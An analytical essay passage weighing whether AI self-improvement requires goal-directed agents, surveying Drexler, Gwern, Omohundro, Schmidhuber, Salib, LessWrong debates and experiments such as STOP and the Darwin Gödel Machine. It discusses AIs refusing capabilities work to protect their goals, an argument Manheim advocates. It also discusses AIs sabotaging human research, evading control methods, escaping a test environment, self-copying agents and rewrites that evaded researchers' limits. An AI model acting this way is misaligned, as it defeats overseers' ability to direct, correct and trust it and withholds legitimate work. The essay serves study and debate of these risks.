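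People wrote Theano's successor, however, using better tools to build better ones, and Drexler acknowledges that people still mediate the feedback. He also argues that progress may look slow for a long time because relieving a single bottleneck, such as data preparation, yields only a small gain while others remain. Relieving all of them, he argues, would transform the field. He supports this with examples but does not measure how many bottlenecks remain.

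Someone or something must also decide which tool to use next. Drexler answers that coordination is a task like any other, so another system can do it. But a system that reads the latest result, picks the next tool and continues until the work is finished fits the definition of an agent fairly well.

### Why competition favours agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that this is no accident. He is responding to an older proposal, which he traces to Holden Karnofsky, to build AI systems only as tools. A tool calculates the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, and leaves the decision to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Drexler's model allows agents for particular tasks, but Gwern's argument still challenges Drexler's claim that there is little reason to build more general ones.

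The economic part of the argument is that people hold a process back more as the machines in it improve. If people account for half the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else, even infinitely, can at most double its rate. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partners' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

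Gwern puts more weight on a less familiar claim, that agents are also better at learning. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, which design to try and which experiment to run. His examples range from networks that concentrate their computing on the important parts of an image to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that the records did not contain, and rose from professional to superhuman strength.

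*Active learning*, in which a system picks the examples that it wants labelled, shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose that a system must find the point between 0 and 1 at which the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", and that every label costs money. A passive system receives labels for random points. After $n$ labels, the nearest "no" and the nearest "yes" are typically about $1/n$ apart, so finding the change to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes a number of labels on the order of

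$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

An active system asks about the midpoint. The answer rules out half the line, and the system asks about the midpoint of what remains. Each label halves the uncertainty, so it needs only about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the passive system needs roughly a thousand labels and the active one needs ten.

An experiment in AI research is like a very expensive data label. A system that uses the results of each training run to plan the next could need far fewer runs than one that only analyses the results people give it. A company that let its systems choose their own experiments would then get ahead, and its competitors would have to do the same.

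Real problems seldom allow gains this large, because labels contain errors and few research questions amount to finding a single point on a line. Gwern cites the improvement from $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a toy problem, and the gains he reports for adaptive experiments in statistics are more like 50 percent. He also admits that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. These difficulties could delay the shift to agents, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing.

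How much of this weakens Drexler's model depends on what counts as an agent. He and Gwern cite some of the same 2017 experiments in which reinforcement learning discovered new network designs. Drexler regards such a search as a service, because people define what to search through and the program returns a design and stops. Gwern regards it as agency, because the program tries a design, observes the result and tries another. Both descriptions are accurate. If such a search counts as an agent, Drexler's cycle already contains agents, and his claim that agents are products of the cycle rather than necessary parts of it is too strong. He can still maintain that none of them needs to have an open-ended goal or rewrite itself.

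The harder problem for Drexler is whether companies would keep developing AI this way. Each additional choice that a company hands over may bring some advantage, and his model doesn't specify where to stop. He wrote in 2019 that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe general agents, and that people would probably build such agents unless someone actively prevented it. His model describes a possible way to develop AI, but lack of demand for agents will not keep companies using it.

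### A tool that recommends an agent

Tools may also lead to agents through the advice they give. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing its owner has, so for almost any goal the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could include copying the software into another design, or lead the owner to consult the tool at every step and follow its recommendations.

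A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan for an agent and then stop. Armstrong claimed only that the argument works in a simple invented case, and said the real question was how far it applies to actual systems. Another commenter expected future tools to grow out of earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. That is a fair reason to doubt a sudden change, but developers now turn language models into agents on purpose, so the change does not have to come from the tool's advice.

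Armstrong also worried that a tool might hide this part of its plan. Drexler's answer depends on what developers optimise the adviser for. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the client follows it and plan B is worth 60, but the client has a 10% chance of following A and a 90% chance of following B. If developers optimise the adviser for *results*, it will recommend B, which has an expected value of 54 against 10 for A, and it can do better still by making its advice more persuasive. If they optimise it for results *on condition that the client follows the advice*, it will recommend A and gain nothing from persuasion.

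This removes the incentive to manipulate the client, but an honest adviser will still rank building an agent first if that is the best way to reach the goal. Despite the title of Armstrong's post, the adviser doesn't have to want to become an agent. It only has to rank plans well, which is also how Veedrac's predictor came to write its script. The new agent would then pursue the goal in the client's question, even if the adviser never valued that goal.

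### A large predictor with a small agent around it

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but he doubts that agents and tools compete in the way Gwern describes and expects them to specialise. In his view, the most efficient way to turn computing into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. A much smaller addition can then put that intelligence to use. He estimates that 99.9 percent of the computing used to make GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into training the predictor, and the rest went into turning it into a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which does the lifting while something else steers.

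If this is right, a bootstrapping loop could use an AI that writes code well without training it at length to pursue results, because the scaffold would supply the agency. The combined system would still have to choose its experiments, as Gwern argues, but most of its knowledge would come from prediction.

Barak's figure describes one early chatbot and may not hold for present models, which companies also train extensively by reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks. A small share of the computing also does not imply a small influence, because a short period of training could determine what a model tends to pursue while adding little to what it knows.

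Gwern also objects, much as janus did to Veedrac, that a model trained to predict human text learns to imitate agents. He came to see this as more than a theoretical concern because GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could play such roles well. This weakens Barak's division between an inert predictor and an active layer around it, although the roles last only as long as the prompt.

### Needing an agent and needing one that cares

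The debate over tools and agents conflates the claim that the self-improvement loop needs agents with the claim that the AI writing the code must value the objective. Gwern's argument is good evidence for the first claim but does not by itself support the second.

The active learner beats the passive system only because it uses each result to choose the next midpoint to test, which takes only a few lines of code. The program has no preference about where the label changes, and it would search a different line just as well if someone gave it one.

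Gwern himself gives a larger example, Google Maps. He suspects that the service has become an agent without anyone intending it, because its owner constantly tests variations on users and keeps those that increase traffic to the service. The whole arrangement chooses, observes and adjusts to increase use, although the part that calculates routes has no preference about how many people use it. Here Gwern's agency and Drexler's tropism are nearly the same, since both describe a direction that the whole arrangement has but none of its calculating parts has.

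Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can match a tool wherever action doesn't help and beat it wherever action does. No similar proof shows that a system that values its objective is at least as good as one that doesn't, because a system can leave the ability to act unused, whereas a preference affects which options it picks. If a writer valued exactly what the evaluator measures, it might try harder or notice more. If it valued something slightly different, it might do worse by the evaluator's standard than a writer that did not care.

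The second claim therefore needs another premise, such as that training a system to be an effective agent also gives it lasting preferences. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to asserting this premise. It says that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whether or not their developers want docile tools. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair tests that weren't working.

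Drexler would reply that a reward in training is a signal for adjusting a system, and that the finished system can do its job without receiving or seeking reward. The signal does end with training, but the adjustments remain, and they might include a lasting preference. The o1 case does not settle the matter either, because the model was overcoming an obstacle to a task that someone had given it, as an effective agent working on request would also do.

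## The view that a writer with goals builds only successors that share them

If training an AI to be an effective agent gives it lasting preferences, it would have a reason to care what its successor pursues, because a more capable successor with other aims could undo what the first AI was working for. Some researchers expect such an AI to improve itself while preserving its goals, while others expect it to refuse the work until it can build a successor it trusts.

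### Why almost any goal gives a reason to improve

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI, whatever its design. He calls them drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is the drive to self-improve. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it plans better, so it has a reason to improve its planning. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, although neither goal includes self-improvement.

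Another drive is to protect the goal itself. Let $U$ measure how well a future satisfies the AI's present goal. When the AI considers a change that would make it pursue some other goal, $V$, it still judges the change by $U$. A future in which a very capable system pursues $V$ will usually score badly on $U$, so the AI avoids the change even if it has no separate wish to stay as it is. By this argument, a writer that valued fast training code would want its successor to value fast training code too.

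In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro imagined an AI that feels nauseous whenever it changes its own source code. He thought it would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to run the changed computations, or by adding a layer on top of its basic code and editing only that layer. Present agents do something similar when they revise their scaffolds but not their weights. Omohundro concluded that it was hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, and compared their urge to the human one behind a self-improvement industry then worth $8 billion a year.

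An AI has reason to treat nausea as a problem only if it already wants something the nausea prevents. A model that works on request has no such reason to improve itself when nobody has asked it to. Omohundro's argument therefore explains why an AI with goals might start improving itself unprompted, but it doesn't show that self-improvement requires such an AI.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

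In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) turned the idea of improvement under a fixed goal into an exact design. He describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

At the start, one part of the program acts in the world, for example by steering a robot, while another part searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms, which are statements that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the rewards. The machine's objective is a utility function such as

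$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. Utility is therefore the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

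The searcher produces candidate rewrites and attempted proofs, looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose that continuing to search is worth 1,000 units of reward, counting any improvements still to come. A rewrite worth 1,050 is then better than waiting, and the machine adopts it once it has the proof. If continuing to search were worth 1,080, the same rewrite would be a mistake, and the machine could not prove it better from sound axioms. Because the machine makes this comparison, Schmidhuber can call each accepted rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and to what the machine can prove.

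The objective survives because the machine uses its current utility function to evaluate every rewrite, including any that would change the utility function itself. It does this by following an acceptance rule, and its proof searcher has no stake in the robot's rewards. An evaluator can therefore provide the protection that Omohundro derives from an AI's wants. If people placed such a rule outside the writer, the rule would protect the objective even when the model proposing the rewrites did not value that objective.

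The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who thought that people could not do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after trying them out. Later systems do the same, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with tests.

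### The difficulty of trusting an equal

Proof is especially difficult when the successor is as good at proving things as the system examining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. Researchers call it *tiling* because each generation should repeat the properties of the one before it, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that writer A acts only when it can prove that an action serves its objective. It considers building B, which will follow the same rule and use the same methods of proof. B will face situations that A cannot foresee, so A cannot check B's actions one at a time and needs a general argument. B acts only when it has proved that an action serves the objective, so if everything B's methods prove is true, B's actions will serve the objective. But A and B use the same methods, so to complete the argument, A would have to use its own methods to prove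 that they never prove anything false.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, shows that A cannot do this if its methods are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box X$ for the statement that the system can prove $X$. The theorem is

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box X \rightarrow X, \text{ then it proves } X.$$

The system can prove that its own proofs of a statement are sound only if it can already prove that statement. So A could trust B's proof that an action was safe only if A could already prove the same thing. That defeats the purpose of building B to handle situations that A cannot foresee.

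A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that every statement it can prove is true. If it could, it could prove that if "0 = 1" has a proof, then 0 equals 1. It can also prove that 0 does not equal 1, so it could prove that "0 = 1" has no proof, and therefore that the system is consistent. But Gödel showed that such a system can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

A could avoid the problem by reasoning from stronger axioms than B's, which would let it justify trusting B's reasoning. B's successor would then need even weaker axioms, so each generation would be logically weaker than the last. This is a drawback in a process meant to produce improvement, although a system with weaker axioms might still be faster and more useful in most other respects.

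*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent needs only to find it likely enough that its successor will serve the objective. Armstrong did not show that the agent's properties would then persist. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular circumstances.

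Löb's theorem therefore rules out certain guarantees about successors, but it is an obstacle to building them only for a writer that insists on proving that its successor will preserve an objective. A model that is indifferent to the objective can write and hand over the training code without such a proof.

### Why an AI might refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI with goals would usually decline to improve itself, even if it did not demand proof. He starts from the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: its goals might differ from its makers', it would find resources and self-protection useful for almost any goal, and nobody knows how to make it reliably share its makers' goals. He argues that these reasons apply equally when the maker is an AI. When Salib writes of AIs' wants and fears, he means only that a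 goal-directed system would act as if it had them.

Unlike a person, an AI can copy its objective function into its successor, but the successor can still end up working against it. Salib illustrates this with an AI that makes paperclips. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so the copied function may give the successor credit only for its own paperclips. The first AI would then have created a more capable competitor for the same metal.

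The first AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score. That removes the rivalry, but an AI may not have learned to want what its objective function rewards. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which needed a key, in an environment with more chests than keys, then moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

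Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the normal result of training by reward. Many goals produce the same behaviour as the intended one during training, and some are easier to plan around. For example, it is easier to plan a morning around food than around the number of one's descendants. Developers also discard systems that visibly try to manipulate their reward, which removes some of the systems that pursue reward directly.

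Suppose the paperclip AI has learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same objective function, finds that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, so it is an improvement by the measure people chose, but it is a disaster by the first AI's values because it uses up metal that could have been bent. To prevent this, the first AI would have to locate its preference for bending among billions of weights and install it in the successor. Salib points out that people face much the same difficulty when they try to read a model's goals. A model can pass on some traits without reading its own weights, since another model trained on its outputs may pick them up, but the first AI could not be sure that its preference for bending would be one of them.

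In Salib's example, the writer's own preference for bending keeps it from building a successor that would serve the encoded objective better. An AI indifferent to bending would have no objection to the successor that casts, and would build it.

Salib then asks when an AI would recognise this danger. He considers three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with the first AI's goals. He works out what would follow from each order in which these abilities might appear.

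| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, before adjusting for probability |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
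| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |

He thinks that easier abilities will generally appear first, and that seeing the risk is the easiest. An AI that sets out to improve itself has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways. That understanding is most of what it needs to see the risk, whereas improving itself also takes expert skill in machine learning. Alignment comes last because few of the capable systems one could build are aligned. An AI searching for an aligned system would probably find many unaligned improvements along the way.

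As evidence, Salib notes that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the field, and no one has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the arguments. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

He also adjusts the estimates of danger to account for the conditions that would make each order likely. For example, if AIs learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would probably be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. An order that looks dangerous at first may therefore occur mainly in a world that is safer for other reasons.

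The prediction is weakest in assuming that an AI that sees a risk will act on it. GPT-4 could reproduce the argument in its explanation without having any goal to protect. People who understand the argument also continue to build more capable AI, often because they expect competitors to do so. Salib thinks that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and identical copies could predict one another's choices. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

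Salib's argument excludes narrow AI that has no awareness of its own situation. In a footnote, he says that people might use such AI to improve other AI, which he regards as a serious danger but not as self-improvement in the classic sense. A shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum compares such a system to a superhuman chess engine. This exception covers only part of the question, because a model could know that it was an AI, understand that its successor might have different goals, and still not care. That understanding would give the model a reason to refuse only if it had goals that the successor could frustrate.

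### How a writer with goals might proceed anyway

Several readers of the shorter version objected that an AI could become more capable without changing its goals. One said that a person running as software could safely use faster processors or more memory, and could perhaps add a calculator or a search engine. Another suggested that an AI make temporary copies of itself, delete each one after its task, and forbid the copies from copying themselves. Others mentioned learning more about the world, building narrow systems for particular jobs, and making small changes with backups.

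Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but he doubted that these would transform an AI's abilities. A large enough increase in speed might also change what a system pursued. He also replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore its old version. That answers the suggestion about backups if the changed AI controls them, but not if a separate program tests the new version and restores the old one.

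Much of this disagreement depends on whether the writer changes its scaffold or its weights. A new scaffold poses less risk to the writer's goals than a newly trained model does, although a changed prompt could still redirect the whole system. If scaffold changes can improve the system only up to a point, the writer's reluctance to build a successor with different goals becomes an obstacle just when the process needs new weights to continue.

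Goals also differ in how hard they are to pass on. If an AI wanted only to increase the number in a particular counter, it could build the counter into its successor's evaluator and test the successor against it. It could not test this way for a goal as vague as human flourishing. AIs with simple goals might therefore resume self-improvement before AIs that share human values. Salib's account of misgeneralisation limits this objection, since a simple objective function can produce goals that are neither simple nor easy to read.

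An AI with goals might also accept some risk. Let $S$ be the value, by its present goal, of building no successor. Let $G$ be the value if it builds one that shares the goal, and $B$ the value if it builds one that does not. If the successor shares the goal with probability $q$, building it has the higher expected value when

$$qG + (1-q)B > S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{S-B}{G-B}.$$

With $S = 10$, $G = 100$ and $B = 0$, the AI should build the successor if $q$ is above 10 percent. If the AI could already achieve 90 without a successor, $q$ would have to exceed 90 percent. So an AI that can currently do little for its goal might build a successor that is very unlikely to share that goal, rather than wait for alignment.

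In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges near-future AI systems not to take such odds. He argues that a model that helps build a better one is creating its own replacement, and that its company will shape the replacement to the company's goals and then discard the old model. But a model that expected to be replaced whether or not it helped would put a low value on refusing, and a low $S$ in the inequality above makes building the successor easier to justify.

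Commenters on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argued that competition might keep an AI from refusing, since it might reason that another company's AI would go ahead anyway. It would also face pressure to believe whatever kept it productive, such as that current methods were good enough to align its successor. One reply was that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and more capable AIs would become surer and better at coordinating. This helps only if they become surer before they have built those successors.

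Another commenter guessed, without an experiment, that an AI as good at research as a top human would find safe ways to improve fairly easily. It could choose its own lessons and experiment on a copy of itself and of the process that created it. The methods that produced it would already be known to work on systems much like it. People have no comparable starting point when they try to give their values to a machine, so Salib's claim that AIs and people face roughly equal difficulty may be too strong.

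Developers can also order a model to build a successor. Manheim concedes that a company whose model refuses can keep trying until it gets one that agrees, or can punish refusal in training. One commenter added that a careless company could stop a model from secretly holding back by using methods designed to control untrustworthy AI. A preference against building successors would then have to survive training meant to remove it.

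One commenter described a tabletop exercise, with people playing the AIs, in which the AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not expect to control the more capable systems that would result. Another recalled an exercise in which the American AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in power, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. Neither exercise is evidence about how a language model responds to the same request.

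### Writers that do not care may go first

KvmanThinking (2025), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, asked in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* how an AI could ever get past this obstacle. KvmanThinking reasoned that an AI that altered its own weights would risk changing its goals, and that keeping them would require understanding so deep that an AI that had it could already take over the world. Self-improvement could then hardly be how the AI became powerful enough to do so.

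A commenter called faul_sname suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves might be ones that did not care about keeping their values, and that these would outcompete the ones that did. If 99 of 100 AI agents refuse to build a successor because it would probably not advance their goals, the successor will come from the remaining one, which either does not care or wrongly believes that its successor will share its goals.

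KvmanThinking replied that anything with goals wants them advanced, so an AI that was goal-directed enough to improve itself but didn't care about its successor's goals would be very unusual. faul_sname asked whether a language model in a loop, which describes any ordinary coding agent, was such an unusual case.

The answer was that each call to the model produces a single token, and that the model cares only about that token. If it could build another system during that call, it would want that system to care about the token in the same way. This argument treats the training loss as a preference, which is the point in dispute. Even if the model did have such a preference, it would have little reason to refuse AI research, because a successor trained next month cannot change a token it has already produced.

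faul_sname described what an agent does when someone asks it to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. It looks for operations to merge or reorder, and it writes tests to check that the old and new versions give nearly the same output. It is very unlikely to investigate whether the kernel will help to train a competing AI and then plan to sabotage that AI. This was an observation about typical behaviour, with no count of cases behind it, but it fits the way companies already use agents to optimise training code.

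faul_sname also described people who tell an agent to earn money and, once it has earned twice its running costs, to start a copy of itself with the same instructions. Agents were too unreliable for this in late 2025, but faul_sname expected at least one to manage it by the end of 2026. Like the paperclip sentence in Veedrac's script, the instructions would carry the objective from copy to copy, whether or not the model preferred that they did.

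Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another commenter, asked why anyone should be confident that a system able to improve itself would have the kind of utility function that preserves its values. KvmanThinking repeated the argument that an AI with goal $U$ would avoid changing its goal to $V$. JBlack pointed out that KvmanThinking was assuming what Hatfield-Dodds had questioned, since the argument applies only to systems that already behave as if they had a steady goal.

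Charlie Steiner first argued that values that vary with context do not preserve themselves in this way, then partly withdrew the argument. One can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function over whole histories, and he conceded that such functions might often favour self-preservation too. But people and language models do not get their inconsistent behaviour from a randomly drawn utility function, so he thought Hatfield-Dodds's question was still open.

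Steiner also suggested that a long process of self-modification would tend to end with systems that preserve themselves, even if it began with something as incoherent as a language model or a person. A version that keeps changing its goals will eventually become something else, while one that protects them will persist. If he is right, indifferent writers could start the process and a writer with fixed goals could later take control of it, but those goals need not be the ones that people encoded at the beginning.

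The selection argument becomes stronger as the number of different writers grows. Suppose that each writer declines with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ writers proceeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

This probability is about 63 percent for 100 writers and more than 99 percent for 500. In faul_sname's example the outcome is certain, because one of the 100 is known to be willing.

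However, copies of one model are not independent. They share weights, so whatever makes one copy decline a request will make most of the others decline it too. If the 1 percent represents uncertainty about the model's general disposition, either all 100 copies will proceed or none will, and the chance that any of them proceeds is still 1 percent. Different prompts and the random choice of tokens produce some variation, so the true figure is between 1 percent and the figure for independent copies. Models from different companies are also likely to resemble one another, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

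The writer that proceeds also needs enough skill and computing power to build a better system. If only five independent writers have both, the formula gives about a 5 percent chance that at least one proceeds. But developers who meet a refusal can reword the request, try another model or train the refusal away, so even a small population of capable writers may soon include a willing one.

### Whether present models are indifferent writers

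Josh Snider, answering KvmanThinking's question, pointed out that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had helped create the current ones. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have described agents that carry out a good deal of AI research on request. Present models therefore generally help build their successors without a guarantee that those successors will share their goals.

That behaviour is consistent with indifference, but it has other possible explanations. A model might value being helpful, and so have a lasting preference about how it treats users but none about what its successor pursues. It might expect the successor to share its values because the same company will train both. Or it might not connect a small coding task with the creation of a successor.

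Studies of stated preferences give some reason to doubt that models are indifferent to everything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking better than smaller models' choices did. But a forced choice can produce a ranking even if the model would do nothing to bring about the outcome it picks. Consistent answers also don't show that a model has a preference that would lead it to refuse work or alter its successor.

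A more direct test would have a model improve the same training code several times, with only the description of the system it was for changing. The new system would be described as sharing the model's apparent values in one version and opposing them in another. If the model worked equally well in both, that would support indifference, provided that it believed the descriptions. If it refused or quietly did worse work when the successor would oppose its values, it would be behaving as Salib predicts.

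Refusals outside such a test are hard to interpret, because a company may have arranged them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system card, a document about abilities and safety, for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the passage, which he found in Jonathon Ready's post "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", Anthropic introduced a measure in light of recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. When a model gives poor help with AI research, the cause may therefore be its developer's policy, and someone who sees only the model's answers may be unable to distinguish that policy from the model's own preference.

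## Experiments in which a model rewrites its own scaffold

Testing whether a self-improvement loop works when people give the model an objective is easier than determining why a model helps build its successor. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems in which a language model rewrites its own scaffold, and a score or a substitute for one determines which version writes the next. Most of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged, so a whole experiment can cost less than fifty dollars.

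### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early and very clear example. It resembles Veedrac's paperclip script with the two missing parts, an evaluator and a store, put in. At its centre is an *improver*, a short program that takes three inputs and returns a better version of one of them:

$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

Here $s$ is a program that attempts some task, $L$ is the language model, and $u$ is a utility function that scores any such program. $I$ is the improver, and $s'$ is the program it returns, which should score higher than $s$. The researchers wrote the first improver by hand. It prompts the model for several new versions of $s$, scores each with $u$, and returns the best.

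An improver is itself a program, so it can take the place of $s$. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers. The researchers used the average result on a collection $D$ of tasks, each consisting of a utility function and a starting program:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

An improver scores well if the programs it returns score well. One round of self-improvement is then

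$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

The previous improver, $I_{t-1}$, appears twice because it is both the program that does the improving and the program being improved. Whoever runs the improver passes in the objective, $\hat{u}$, as an argument. Without changing the improver or the model, someone who wanted slower programs could pass in a function that rewards slowness.

To tell the model what to optimise, the improver also sends it a text description of the utility function, based on the function's source code. When the researchers tried a plain English description instead, the model produced fewer substantial improvements. The description of $\hat{u}$ defined the score as an average over a set of tasks but left out the tasks themselves. GPT-4 therefore rewrote the improver without access to the tasks the improver would later work on, so no preference about those particular tasks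 could have guided the rewriting.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program must predict the correct labels for new ten-bit strings after seeing labeled examples, some of which have the wrong label. The correct label depends on whether the number of ones in a fixed set of positions is odd or even, and the program isn't told which positions count. The researchers ran the process five times with GPT-4 and tested each improver on 50 new puzzles. The first improver scored about 61 percent, and the average rose over the next three rounds.

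They then took one of the better improvers, which had gone through four rounds, and ran it unchanged on five other tasks.

| Task | Score with first improver (%) | Score after four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network so as to cut the most links | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The parity puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3 | 56.7 |
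| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |

This improver had become better at improving programs in general, not only at the puzzle that had guided its development. But the researchers picked it for its good performance, so the table doesn't show what the process usually produces.

GPT-4 mostly changed how the improver searched for better programs. Many of its improvers kept a list of the best programs so far and asked for variations on each. Others combined parts of different programs, or accepted worse versions early and became stricter later. One improver from a ten-round run kept the three best programs and adjusted how often it tried something unusual, depending on whether unusual attempts had worked. These search methods are old, but this version of GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before researchers published most of the scaffolds that apply them to language models.

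With weaker models, the same loop made the improver worse. Over 25 runs with GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 12 percent of the runs gained at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often wrong or too simple. For example, it might write code that replaced random strings in a program, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution but more to the improver, whose code was longer. Sometimes the highest-scoring improver mistakenly returned every program unchanged, so progress stopped. With Mixtral, an open model, scores fell more gradually because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

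All three models received the same objective in the same form, so a difference in skill is the obvious explanation. The experiment cannot rule out a difference in motive, because nobody measured what the models valued. The same is true of the later systems described below, whose designers varied the model, the score and the search method but never the model's attitude to the objective. These experiments would look the same whether or not a model had a lasting preference for doing its users' work well. The experiments that leave the weights unchanged also put little pressure on a model with its own goals, since the same model writes every version and no new model threatens those goals.

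Some of STOP's rewrites evaded limits the researchers had set, and the researchers did not think the resulting scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand. STOP also kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could spoil every later round.

### Keeping earlier versions

A loop can recover from bad rewrites if it keeps its earlier versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores every agent it produces in an archive, along with the agent's results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors work. The process starts with one coding agent, whose prompts, tools and control logic form an ordinary code repository that the agent can edit. In each round, the system uses benchmark results to help pick a parent agent from the archive, then gives the parent the record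 of a task, typically one it failed. The parent looks for a weakness that would explain the failure and edits a copy of its own code. The system then runs the edited copy on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive.

The test results take the place of Schmidhuber's proofs. They have more effect on which agents have offspring than on which survive. A child with a low score stays in the archive, and a later round can return to it if the leading agents stop improving.

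*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep several versions. In their system, a model with fixed weights rewrites descriptions of what each part of a program does, then generates the program again from the descriptions alone. This changes the text an agent works from rather than its scaffold, but failing tests guide the rewriting in much the same way. Correcting one description often broke the code for a different part, so revising a single line of versions kept undoing earlier progress. Cheng and colleagues kept any version that no other version matched or beat on every part. Across five models, their method solved 5.7 percentage points more of the benchmark than the best alternative.

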